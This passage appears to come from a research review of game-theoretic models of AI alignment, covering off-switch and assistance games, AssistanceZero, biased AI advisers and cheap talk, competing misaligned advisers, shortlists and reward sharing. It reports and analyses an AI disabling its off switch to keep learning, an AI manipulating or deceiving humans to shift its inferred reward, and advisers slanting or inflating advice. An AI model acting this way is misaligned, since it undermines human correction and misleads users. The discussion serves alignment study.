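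Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a related objection, that an uncertain AI may do better by observing people until it has learned all it can than by letting them shut it down. In the running example, an AI that could learn the action's value another way would also earn 1.4, minus the reward it gives up to do so, without giving anyone a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

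If the AI learns the right answer, the human also gets 1.4 and loses nothing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about what happens if the AI learns a wrong answer, between Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of these games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the truth. Even then, he said, people would probably be far better off with an AI whose goal gave them 99.9% of the utility they could have had than with no AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence would lose it more than it would gain, which can be long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people now know how to state, the AI's best estimate would still be far from human values.

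The dispute is about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% refers to the utility that people get, not to the accuracy of the reward function, which was almost perfect in the AI that picked the worst of a million options. An AI with an uncorrectable error would still have the human's reward function by definition. But it would act like the AI in the last row of the off-switch table, because it would treat actions that the human wanted to veto as good ones.

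### Reading the human's behaviour

An AI also needs a model of how people act on what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the simplest model makes a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and are building one of two shapes. For the first shape, the next block must go at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

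Suppose the robot assumes that the person is just performing the task. It then expects a person who wants the first shape to place a block at the side with certainty, and a person who wants the second to do so with probability 1/2. If the robot initially gave the first shape probability b, seeing a block placed at the side raises that to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the second shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it when b is below 1/3.

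A robot that expects to be taught can instead infer the goal from one move. Someone who wanted the second shape would put a block on top, because only that shape needs one there. So if the person puts a block at the side, they must want the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning gives an optimal solution for a class of games in which one move is enough to identify the goal.

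Such a robot can misread people who aren't trying to teach. Someone who wants the second shape may start at the side without thinking, and the robot will build the first shape instead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is still easier to control, because each shape now has a move that leads to it, whatever the robot believed at the start. This reply is good for people who can try again and learn how the robot responds, but weaker if the first mistake is serious.

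Other mismatches can be worse. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied people who use their actions purely as a code to tell a robot what they have learned. This can work as well as any method, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions differently from how the person meant them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examined people who were still finding out which options they liked. In simulations, an assistant that assumed they already knew could do worse than no assistant.

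The AI may also be able to change the human behaviour it learns from. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI whose first move can be to manipulate the human, such as through deception or propaganda. The human then acts as if they had one reward function if manipulated, and another if not. An AI that can predict this can cause whichever behaviour indicates the reward that is easier to earn.

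In the formal game, θ is fixed before the AI acts, so manipulation can't change the true reward. An AI that recognised the effects of its manipulation would ignore them. Armstrong answers that behaviour alone does not reveal which of the two reward functions is real, and that there would be no problem to solve if the AI could recognise all its manipulative actions. One commenter thought this a minor failing, since no method can be expected to serve people who don't know what they want. But Armstrong's objection also applies to people who knew what they wanted until the AI influenced them.

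### Building assistants

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

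A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early attempts were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant and the person would no longer share a reward. The assistant might then have a reason to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

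AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search needs the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, the result depends on what the human does next, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs. Two of them, as in AlphaZero, suggest moves and estimate future reward. The other two predict the human's next action and give the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house. The search uses these two predictions to estimate each move's result and reward.

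Training also required a simulated human. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best of them finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. Laidlaw and colleagues combined imitation with search, which raised completion to 91% and kept the predictions fairly accurate.

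They compared the result with an assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper, a method similar to the early stages of language model training. They tested both assistants with the simulated human, then with real people, who rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
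| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections, so when it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of that row. These results show that an AI can act usefully under great uncertainty about a shared goal. They do not test the objections about wrong priors, because every house had an exact plan and the assistant trained on houses of the same kind.

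Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, a hidden description of the user's task would be θ, and a second model would judge at the end whether the task was complete. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions and less incentive to persuade the user that unfinished work was done.

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simpler game with many separate rounds. In each round, the human sees that round's θ and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds, and then both see their shared reward. The two have not agreed in advance on what the human's actions mean, so they have to learn this while using those same actions to earn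 reward.

The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward received)

With α = 1, this compares the players with the best pair they could have chosen in hindsight. But the number of pairs grows exponentially. With 10 values of θ and 5 actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that efficient algorithms can succeed with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and that no efficient algorithm can do so with a higher α unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In the long run, the players can be sure of about 63% of the best possible average reward. They can miss out on the rest, even with identical reward functions, because a good joint plan is hard to find.

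In their method, the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly when it does. Regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the upper limit on the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds increases 16-fold. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of policy, regret grows only as fast as √T, and a fourfold increase is enough to halve the limit. The guarantee requires the sequence of θs to be fixed before play begins, so it does not cover an assistant that influences what the human wants. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, so it does not have to judge the human's satisfaction from behaviour alone.

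## Advice from an AI whose preferences differ from the user's

In an assistance game, the human knows the goal and the AI has to work it out. When an AI gives advice, it is usually the AI that knows something about the world that the user doesn't, and the user makes the decision. If their reward functions also differ, the AI has a reason to slant its advice and the user has a reason to discount it.

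### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through in this situation. In the most common version of their model, an adviser learns a number ω that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser could be a phone company's AI that has worked out how large a data plan a customer needs. It sends the user a message, which costs nothing and which the user cannot check. The user then chooses an action a, and the losses are

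user's loss = (a − ω)²

adviser's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The user wants a to equal ω, while the adviser wants it to be higher by b. Both of them know b.

Suppose b is 0.1. If the user believed whatever number the adviser sent, the adviser would send ω + 0.1. A user who expected this would subtract 0.1, but then the adviser would do better by adding 0.2, and so on. The user therefore can't rely on any exact figure.

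A vaguer message can be reliable. Suppose the adviser says only whether ω is below or above some cutoff t. The user's best action is the middle of the interval, which is t/2 after "below" and (1 + t)/2 after "above". For the adviser to be truthful on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between these two actions when ω is exactly t. It wants the action t + b there, so t + b must lie halfway between them:

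t + b = (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) / 2

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3. The user chooses 0.15 if the adviser says "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it says "above 0.3". When ω is 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. It prefers 0.15 when ω is lower and 0.65 when ω is higher, so it never gains by lying.

The upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one. In general, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1, so the adviser can convey at most "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". With b = 0.01, up to seven intervals fit. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0 and the adviser can convey nothing.

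The average squared distance from the middle of an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12. The user's expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. With no advice, the user would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or 0.083. The players know each other's goals and make no mistakes, so the whole loss of 0.031 comes from the conflict between those goals.

This hurts the adviser too. Its expected loss is always b² more than the user's, for a total of 0.041 here. If the user could see ω, the adviser would lose only 0.01. The adviser would therefore gain if it could bind itself to tell the truth, much as the players of the donation game would gain from a binding agreement to give.

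The advice can also carry no information. Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk* that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser sends messages at random and the user ignores them. The words have no fixed meaning, so the adviser could use the names of football teams if both sides understood the code. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals.

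### Listening or delegating

The user could instead let the adviser choose the action. The adviser would choose ω + b, so the user would lose b², or 0.01, whatever the state. This is less than a third of the loss from acting on its advice.

| Bias b | Most intervals | User's loss from listening | User's loss from delegating | User's loss from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0833 |
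| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

When the bias b is small, the loss from listening is roughly b/3. Making the bias ten times smaller cuts this loss about tenfold, but it cuts the loss from delegating a hundredfold. Delegating is better than listening whenever the adviser can convey any information, and better than deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29.

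In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein showed more generally that delegating is better as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the user's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the user worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A reliable veto helped in the off-switch game because the human knew what the proposed action was worth. Here only the adviser knows, and an adviser that could be vetoed chooses its proposals partly to get them accepted.

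Delegating a decision is not always better than listening to advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior can blur the reports in a way that weakens the junior's reason to distort them. For some levels of conflict, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns only which action is best for them, while one who has to persuade a listener may look for information that is equally useful to both, because the listener discounts anything else. Listening is better when this happens. The same could be true of an AI that chooses which documents to search before it answers.

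Listening to an AI's advice can also lead to the same outcome as delegating the decision to it. If the user can only accept or reject one offer and will follow the advice, the AI recommends whatever it would have chosen itself.

The case for delegating to an AI also depends on knowing its bias. Suppose b is 0.1 with probability 0.99 but 3 with probability 0.01, and nothing limits the action. Delegating then loses 0.0999 on average, which is worse than deciding alone. The user also needs the bias to be similar in every state, unlike that of the AI in an earlier example, which agreed with a human about all but one of a million options and picked the worst.

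### How AI advisers and their users behave

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models act as the adviser. They told each model the state, the bias b and both payoff rules, and asked for one short message. They scored the messages from 0 (no information about the state) to 1 (full information), and left one model out of the averages because it often broke the required format. As b rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the average score fell from 0.96 to 0.82. The most informative equilibrium would have scored 0.53 at the lower bias and 0.18 at the higher one.

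The models mostly reported ω + b. A user who knew b could subtract it and lose nothing, while a user who acted on the reported number would lose b², the same loss as from delegating the decision to the model. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some models could still work out or recall the equilibrium. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the best model stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages.

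This is weak evidence that the models are honest when honesty is against their interests. The "user" was a statistical procedure that learned how each model's messages related to the state. With such a user, an adviser loses b² by revealing the state exactly and more by reporting only an interval that contains it, so the models had nothing to gain from being vague.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied an adviser that learns by trial and error from its own reward, facing a user who always knows its current policy and responds optimally. When the two had the same preferences, the adviser learned to be informative even if it started by sending messages at random. In simulations with 21 states, it always secured at least 98% of the possible benefit but never all of it. Because the adviser sometimes experimented with random messages, the user treated every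 message with some caution, and the adviser learned to exaggerate to compensate.

When the adviser was biased, its policy never stopped changing. In the typical simulation, it sent the same message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it revealed almost everything but kept inflating its reports as the user corrected for the inflation. The adviser and the user both did better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's limit therefore applies to advice that has reached an equilibrium, and a user who keeps up with a changing adviser can learn more. A user who fell behind would be misled by the latest inflation.

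Evidence on whether real users correct for bias is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice brought the choices of people with different initial leanings closer together, even though the AI tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its evidence suggests this happened partly because the advice contained useful information. In its theoretical model, users who understand how the AI slants its messages can recover the information in them.

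In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may have ignored advice they said they trusted, or they may have learned nothing that should have changed their donations, which depend on values as well as facts.

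The model also assumes that the adviser can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an older approach in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what it says. In the example above, such an adviser would reveal the whole truth. If it stayed silent about some states, the user would respond to silence with the average of those states, so the adviser would rather reveal the highest of them, then the next highest, and so on. Training an AI to be honest, or letting users check its sources, brings the AI closer to this case, although many claims that people ask about are hard to check.

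### Competition between misaligned advisers

A user who can't find an aligned adviser may still do well by consulting several misaligned ones. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. Each AI's preferences favor good outcomes for patients, but also prescriptions of its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies, X and Y, and each AI assigns an extra 0.4 to a prescription of its own company's drug. For one patient, the values might be as follows.

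| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Value to X's AI | Value to Y's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Drug Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Y's AI prefers the wrong drug for this patient, and X's AI would do the same for other patients. But the average of the two AIs' values for a prescription is always the patient's benefit plus 0.2, because every prescription gives the extra 0.4 to exactly one of them.

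In general, let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of the i-th AI. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the AIs' utility functions, so the condition is that the user's utility, up to a constant, lies within ε of it. In the example, ε is 0. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

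Each AI's provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines what the AI will say given any facts and earlier messages. The user sees these rules, talks to the AIs and then acts. All the AIs have the same information, and the providers' rules form a Nash equilibrium. Collina and colleagues proved three results about how well the user does.

The first assumes that a single, perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action given everything the user and the AIs know. In any equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with that aligned AI. Suppose the user did worse. If any one provider switched to the aligned AI's rule, the user would take the best action and gain more than 2ε. The weighted average of the AIs' utilities follows the user's to within ε, so it would rise too. At least one AI would therefore gain, and its provider would want to switch, so this would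 not be an equilibrium. In the drug example, whenever concealment harms patients on average, it also leaves at least one of the companies worse off.

The second result covers a user who isn't a perfect strategist. This user honestly reports their current estimates in every round of conversation, then chooses better-looking actions with higher probability. An aligned AI only needs to be able to teach the user roughly how good each action is. This is possible if the user's information and the AIs' are substitutes, meaning that learning one is less useful to someone who already has the other. The user again loses at most 2ε, plus one term for errors in the estimates and another for choosing imperfectly. But the guarantee for the estimates improves very slowly. With two actions, it takes about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 99% probability. Real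 conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

In the third result, the user tests all the AIs and then deals only with the one that gives the highest expected utility. The user again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, this time without any assumption about how much an aligned AI could teach. The user would choose a provider that switched to the aligned rule. Switching could be worthwhile even without a direct reward for being chosen, because every AI's utility in the model depends on the user's final action.

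It matters that the providers respond to one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and each defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor's AI gets 2 for convicting a guilty person, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. A defence lawyer's AI gets 2 for acquitting an innocent person, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and 0 for a conviction. The judge's utility is the sum of the two AIs' utilities, which meets the condition because the scale is arbitrary.

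Suppose each AI acts as if it were the only adviser. The prosecutor's AI says nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence's AI says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant it calls innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge breaks ties by acquitting. The judge's expected utility is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening. But if the prosecutor's AI takes the defence's AI into account, it can double its own expected utility, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing who is guilty. The judge is then always right and gets a utility of 2.

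### Does a market of AIs meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested how closely weighted averages of AIs could match a user on three sets of data.

| Data | Stand-in for the user | AIs | Squared error of best weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: 1,000 moral scenarios | A language model told to use common sense | 100 rewordings of the same instructions | 52% below best single AI |
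| MovieLens: film ratings | Average rating by human viewers | 100 rewordings of instructions to rate films | 75% below best single AI |
| OpinionQA: public opinion surveys | Individual people who took the surveys | 9 language models | Consistently below best single AI |

Combinations of AIs with quite different instructions, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, also did better than any one of them. The weights mattered, and on MovieLens a simple average did worse than the best single AI.

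These tests are easier to pass than the condition in the theorems, which limits the largest error rather than the average squared error. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell by about 31% on ETHICS and by half on MovieLens, a clear improvement but far from a perfect match. The ETHICS test also used the same language model for the "user" and the AIs.

Equilibria were also computed for small games in which the user picks the best of up to six AIs. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second AI made a significant difference.

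The condition fails when the AIs share a bias. Suppose the patient in the earlier example could also go without drugs, with a benefit of 0.5. Going without is better for the patient than drug Y, but the AIs value it at only 0.5 on average, compared with 0.6 for Y. Both companies prefer selling some drug to selling none, so no weighting of their AIs' values removes the bias. The best possible ε is now 0.1, so the theorem's bound on the doctor's loss is 0.2.

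Collina and colleagues also consider AIs whose designers all aim at the user's utility but make random errors. With enough AIs, the errors average out. For 10 actions and 10 possible sets of facts, 415 AIs are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But the errors must be independent. A few companies that train similar models on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of their models would not help much.

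### What commitment changes

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser decides what to say after seeing the facts. In Collina and colleagues' model, providers commit to a rule beforehand, and the user knows the rule. In the example with b = 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is the user's plus 0.01 under any rule the user understands. An adviser that could commit to a rule would therefore choose one that reveals everything, and the user's loss of 0.031 would disappear even with only one adviser. The judge still needs competing advisers, because an adviser for one side can gain by committing to a rule that conceals something.

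Collina and colleagues argue that commitment suits current AI, since providers train a model at great expense and then deploy it with fixed weights. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that AI advisers speak after seeing the facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Fixed weights determine how the model will respond to any facts, but they only count as commitment if users can learn the policy and the provider expects users to react when it changes.

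The learning adviser of Calvano and colleagues fails the second test. It has a definite policy at every moment, but it learns by trying out single messages, and the user can't tell which messages are experiments. The adviser therefore never learns how the user would respond to a more honest policy. Collina and colleagues expect models without commitment to become more relevant as AI agents remember more and change over time.

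Their results also assume that the user draws correct conclusions from what the AIs say and that providers reach an equilibrium, although finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games. The providers choose their rules only once, so the theorems don't cover companies that maintain a shared silence for years by retaliating against any that break it.

### Shortlists for users who make mistakes

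An AI can also help by narrowing the options, even if it knows nothing that the user doesn't. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that shows the user the top few items in its own ranking. The user picks from these but sometimes ranks them wrongly. The AI is misaligned only in that its ranking differs from the user's true one, and it doesn't try to influence the user for its own ends.

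In the main example, a driver chooses among three routes. Only the best, route 1, has any value. The driver's true ranking is 1, 2, 3, but one time in ten the driver mistakes route 2 for the best. A map app shows two of the routes.

| Routes shown | Chance of choosing route 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (no app) | 90% |
| 1 and 2 (app ranks them as the driver does) | 90% |
| 1 and 3 (app ranks route 3 above route 2) | 100% |
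| 2 and 3 (app ranks route 1 last) | 0% |

An app with exactly the driver's preferences doesn't help, because it keeps route 2, the one route that the driver confuses with the best. An app that wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2 leaves out route 2, so the driver can't make that mistake. This app helps because its errors differ from the driver's.

Song and colleagues proved a more general result that covers a broad class of random errors and lets the AI make mistakes too. Suppose one AI ranks two items in the user's order, and a second AI swaps them but is otherwise identical. The user does better with the second AI if the two items are the least valuable, and worse if one of them is the most valuable. If only the user's favourite has any value, the best AI ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of the user's order.

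Between these extremes, the swap tends to help if some other item is worth far more than the two swapped ones, the user is fairly accurate, and the swapped items are far apart in the user's ranking. It tends to hurt if the user is very inaccurate or both swapped items are nearly as good as the best one.

This is because a good second choice is a useful backup. Suppose there is also a route 4, and routes 1 to 4 are worth 10, 8, 0 and 0. An app that shares the driver's ranking normally shows routes 1 and 2, which gives the driver 9.8 on average. If it overlooks route 1, it shows routes 2 and 3, and the driver still gets 8. An app that ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2 normally gives the driver 10, but gives 0 if it overlooks route 1. The aligned app is therefore better if both apps overlook route 1 more than about 2.4% of the time.

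The model also leaves out the order of real shortlists, although people tend to favour what they see first. An app that was certain route 1 was the driver's favourite could just recommend it. Shortlists are more useful when an AI is unsure what a user wants, or has to serve many people with the same list.

### One shortlist for many users

Song and colleagues consider two goals for an AI that serves people with different preferences. One is to maximise average utility. The other, which they call uplift, is for every type of user to do better than they would alone.

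Average utility is highest when the AI always shows the same, best-chosen list. No known efficient method finds this list in every case, but a standard optimisation technique found it in under three minutes for 20 items and 720 types of user. This list can still leave some people worse off. If 99% of users share the same tastes and 1% have completely different ones, the list will suit the majority, and the minority may do worse than if they had chosen from everything.

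A randomised shortlist can make uplift possible where a fixed one can't. Suppose someone choosing from a very long menu finds their favourite dish only 5% of the time. A fixed shortlist without that dish reduces this to zero. If the AI includes the dish one time in ten, and the person then picks it 90% of the time, their chance of getting it rises to 9%. Everyone else loses little, because they can usually tell the extra dish isn't for them.

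If each person values only their favourite item, and at least one item is nobody's favourite, showing only everyone's favourites achieves uplift, provided the list is long enough to hold them all. This removes some possible mistakes without removing anything that anyone wants. In general, even deciding whether uplift is possible is computationally hard.

They also tested shortlists on data about people's sushi preferences, with a menu of three kinds out of five. The menu with the highest average utility benefited far fewer people than the alternatives at most levels of user accuracy. A menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both average utility and the share of people who benefited. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, all the menus helped a smaller share of people, since someone who rarely makes mistakes gains little from a shorter menu and may lose their favourite. The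 rankings came from real people, but the researchers had to assume how much each person valued each kind and how often people chose wrongly.

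## How much weight on others' rewards makes cooperation stable

In the donation game both players act, whereas an adviser only sends messages. The players withhold if each cares only about its own payoff, and give if each maximises the sum. As each puts more weight on the other's payoff, giving becomes the better choice well before their reward functions are the same.

### The threshold in the donation game

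Suppose each player keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives the remaining share, 1 − s, of the other's. A gift costs the giver 1 and brings the other player 3, so after sharing it changes the giver's payoff by

−s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s

whatever the other player does. This is positive when s is below 3/4. For a gift that costs c and brings the other player b, the change is b(1 − s) − cs, so giving is better when s is below b/(b + c).

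| Share kept | Both give | Only the first gives | Neither gives | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | Neither gives |
| 0.8 | 2, 2 | −0.2, 2.2 | 0, 0 | Neither gives |
| 0.75 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | Every outcome |
| 0.7 | 2, 2 | 0.2, 1.8 | 0, 0 | Both give |
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Both give |

Sharing moves payoff between the players without adding any, so each outcome's total is the same in every row. At the threshold, each player still values its own original payoff three times as much as the other's.

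The correlation between the two players' mixed payoffs is zero at s = 3/4, where each player's mixed payoff depends entirely on what the other one does. A gift changes the giver's mixed payoff by 3 − 4s and the other player's by 4s − 1, and the correlation has the same sign as the product of these two numbers. When s is between 1/2 and 1, the second number is positive, so the correlation is positive when giving raises the giver's mixed payoff and negative when it lowers it.

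This match holds because a gift has the same effects whatever the other player does. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better against a defector when s is below 0.8, but better against a cooperator only when s is below 0.6. Between these values, one player cooperates and the other defects in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. The correlation passes through zero when s is about 0.71, but the players' best choices don't change there.

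### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, turn this threshold into a measure for any number of players. Each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the other players' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest share s of their own reward that players can keep while cooperating is still the best choice for every player, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough. In the donation game, the level is 3/4.

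The level can't be lower than 1/n. If everyone keeps 1/n of their own reward, each player receives the average of all the rewards, so each wants the total to be as large as possible. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if cooperating always raises the total, so at 1/n cooperating is always each player's best choice.

Reward sharing can be treated as a contract between selfish agents, which doesn't require anyone to become altruistic. Two players of the donation game would both sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 0 without it. It is less certain that players of chicken would sign. In one version of that game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 1, and mutual defection earns nothing. The self-interest level is 2/3, but a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to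 sign a contract that leads to 3.

The contract also requires both players' rewards to be measured in the same units. If we triple the first player's payoffs, its preferences stay the same, but in the new numbers its gift lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 3. It will then give only if the second player hands over at least as large a share of its rewards as the first keeps of its own, so at least one of them can keep no more than half of its own rewards. The self-interest level therefore fails one of Turner's requirements for a measure of alignment, that rescaling one player's payoffs should not change the result.

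### Sharing with the right players

Equal sharing can be wasteful in larger groups. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which the giver again gives up 1 to produce 3. In the symmetrical game, the other two players receive 1.5 each. In the cyclical game, the players form a ring and the next player receives all 3.

With equal sharing, a giver gets back (1 − s)/2 of each other player's gain. In both games, giving changes the giver's payoff by −s + 3(1 − s)/2, so the level is 3/5. But in the cyclical game, half of what each player shares goes to someone whose choice doesn't affect that player's reward. If each player instead shares only with the player who gives to it, the calculation is the same as for two players, and everyone can keep 3/4 of their own reward. Redirecting the shares doesn't help in the symmetrical game, because every player depends equally on both of the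 others.

Willis and colleagues call the best level under unequal, or directed, sharing the general self-interest level. They define it by the player who keeps the smallest share of their own rewards, and find it with a linear program. The difference between equal and directed sharing grows with the size of the group.

| Game and method of sharing | 3 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
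| Symmetrical, either method | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cyclical, equal sharing | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cyclical, directed sharing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Even at a level of 0.03, each agent puts three times as much weight on its own reward as on any one other agent's, so the agents are not almost entirely selfless. With n players, the level under equal sharing is 3/(n + 2), and each other player receives a share of 1/(n + 2). The level falls as n grows because there are more agents to share with, which makes levels hard to compare between groups of different sizes.

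Many real groups fall between these two patterns. In a ring where players' effect on one another halves with each step of distance, everyone can keep at least 3/7 of their own reward, however large the ring. If one "tycoon" deals with all the others and they deal only with the tycoon, directed sharing doesn't raise the share players can keep, because the tycoon has to reward everyone out of one income.

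### Games that unfold over time

In a Markov game, agents can cooperate to different degrees and the effects may come much later, so the self-interest level can rarely be derived by hand. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training agents in three simulated worlds.

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers.
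- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater, everyone, or everyone except the eater.

The researchers first trained a single agent that kept all its reward, then added others one at a time. They continued training as they lowered, in steps, the share that each agent kept. This was a hard test because the agents had to abandon selfish habits before they could cooperate. The estimated level is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any share.

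| Share kept | Weight on own reward, relative to one other agent's | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Each average comes from five training runs. The Clean Up estimate is less certain because the difference between the averages at 0.29 and 0.25 had a p-value of 0.06. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.1, but with the more common 0.05 they would have placed the level one step higher.

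In Clean Up, sharing rewards made specialisation worthwhile. Before sharing was introduced, three agents in one recorded run cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to pick them. After it was introduced, one agent cleaned full time and picked nothing, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

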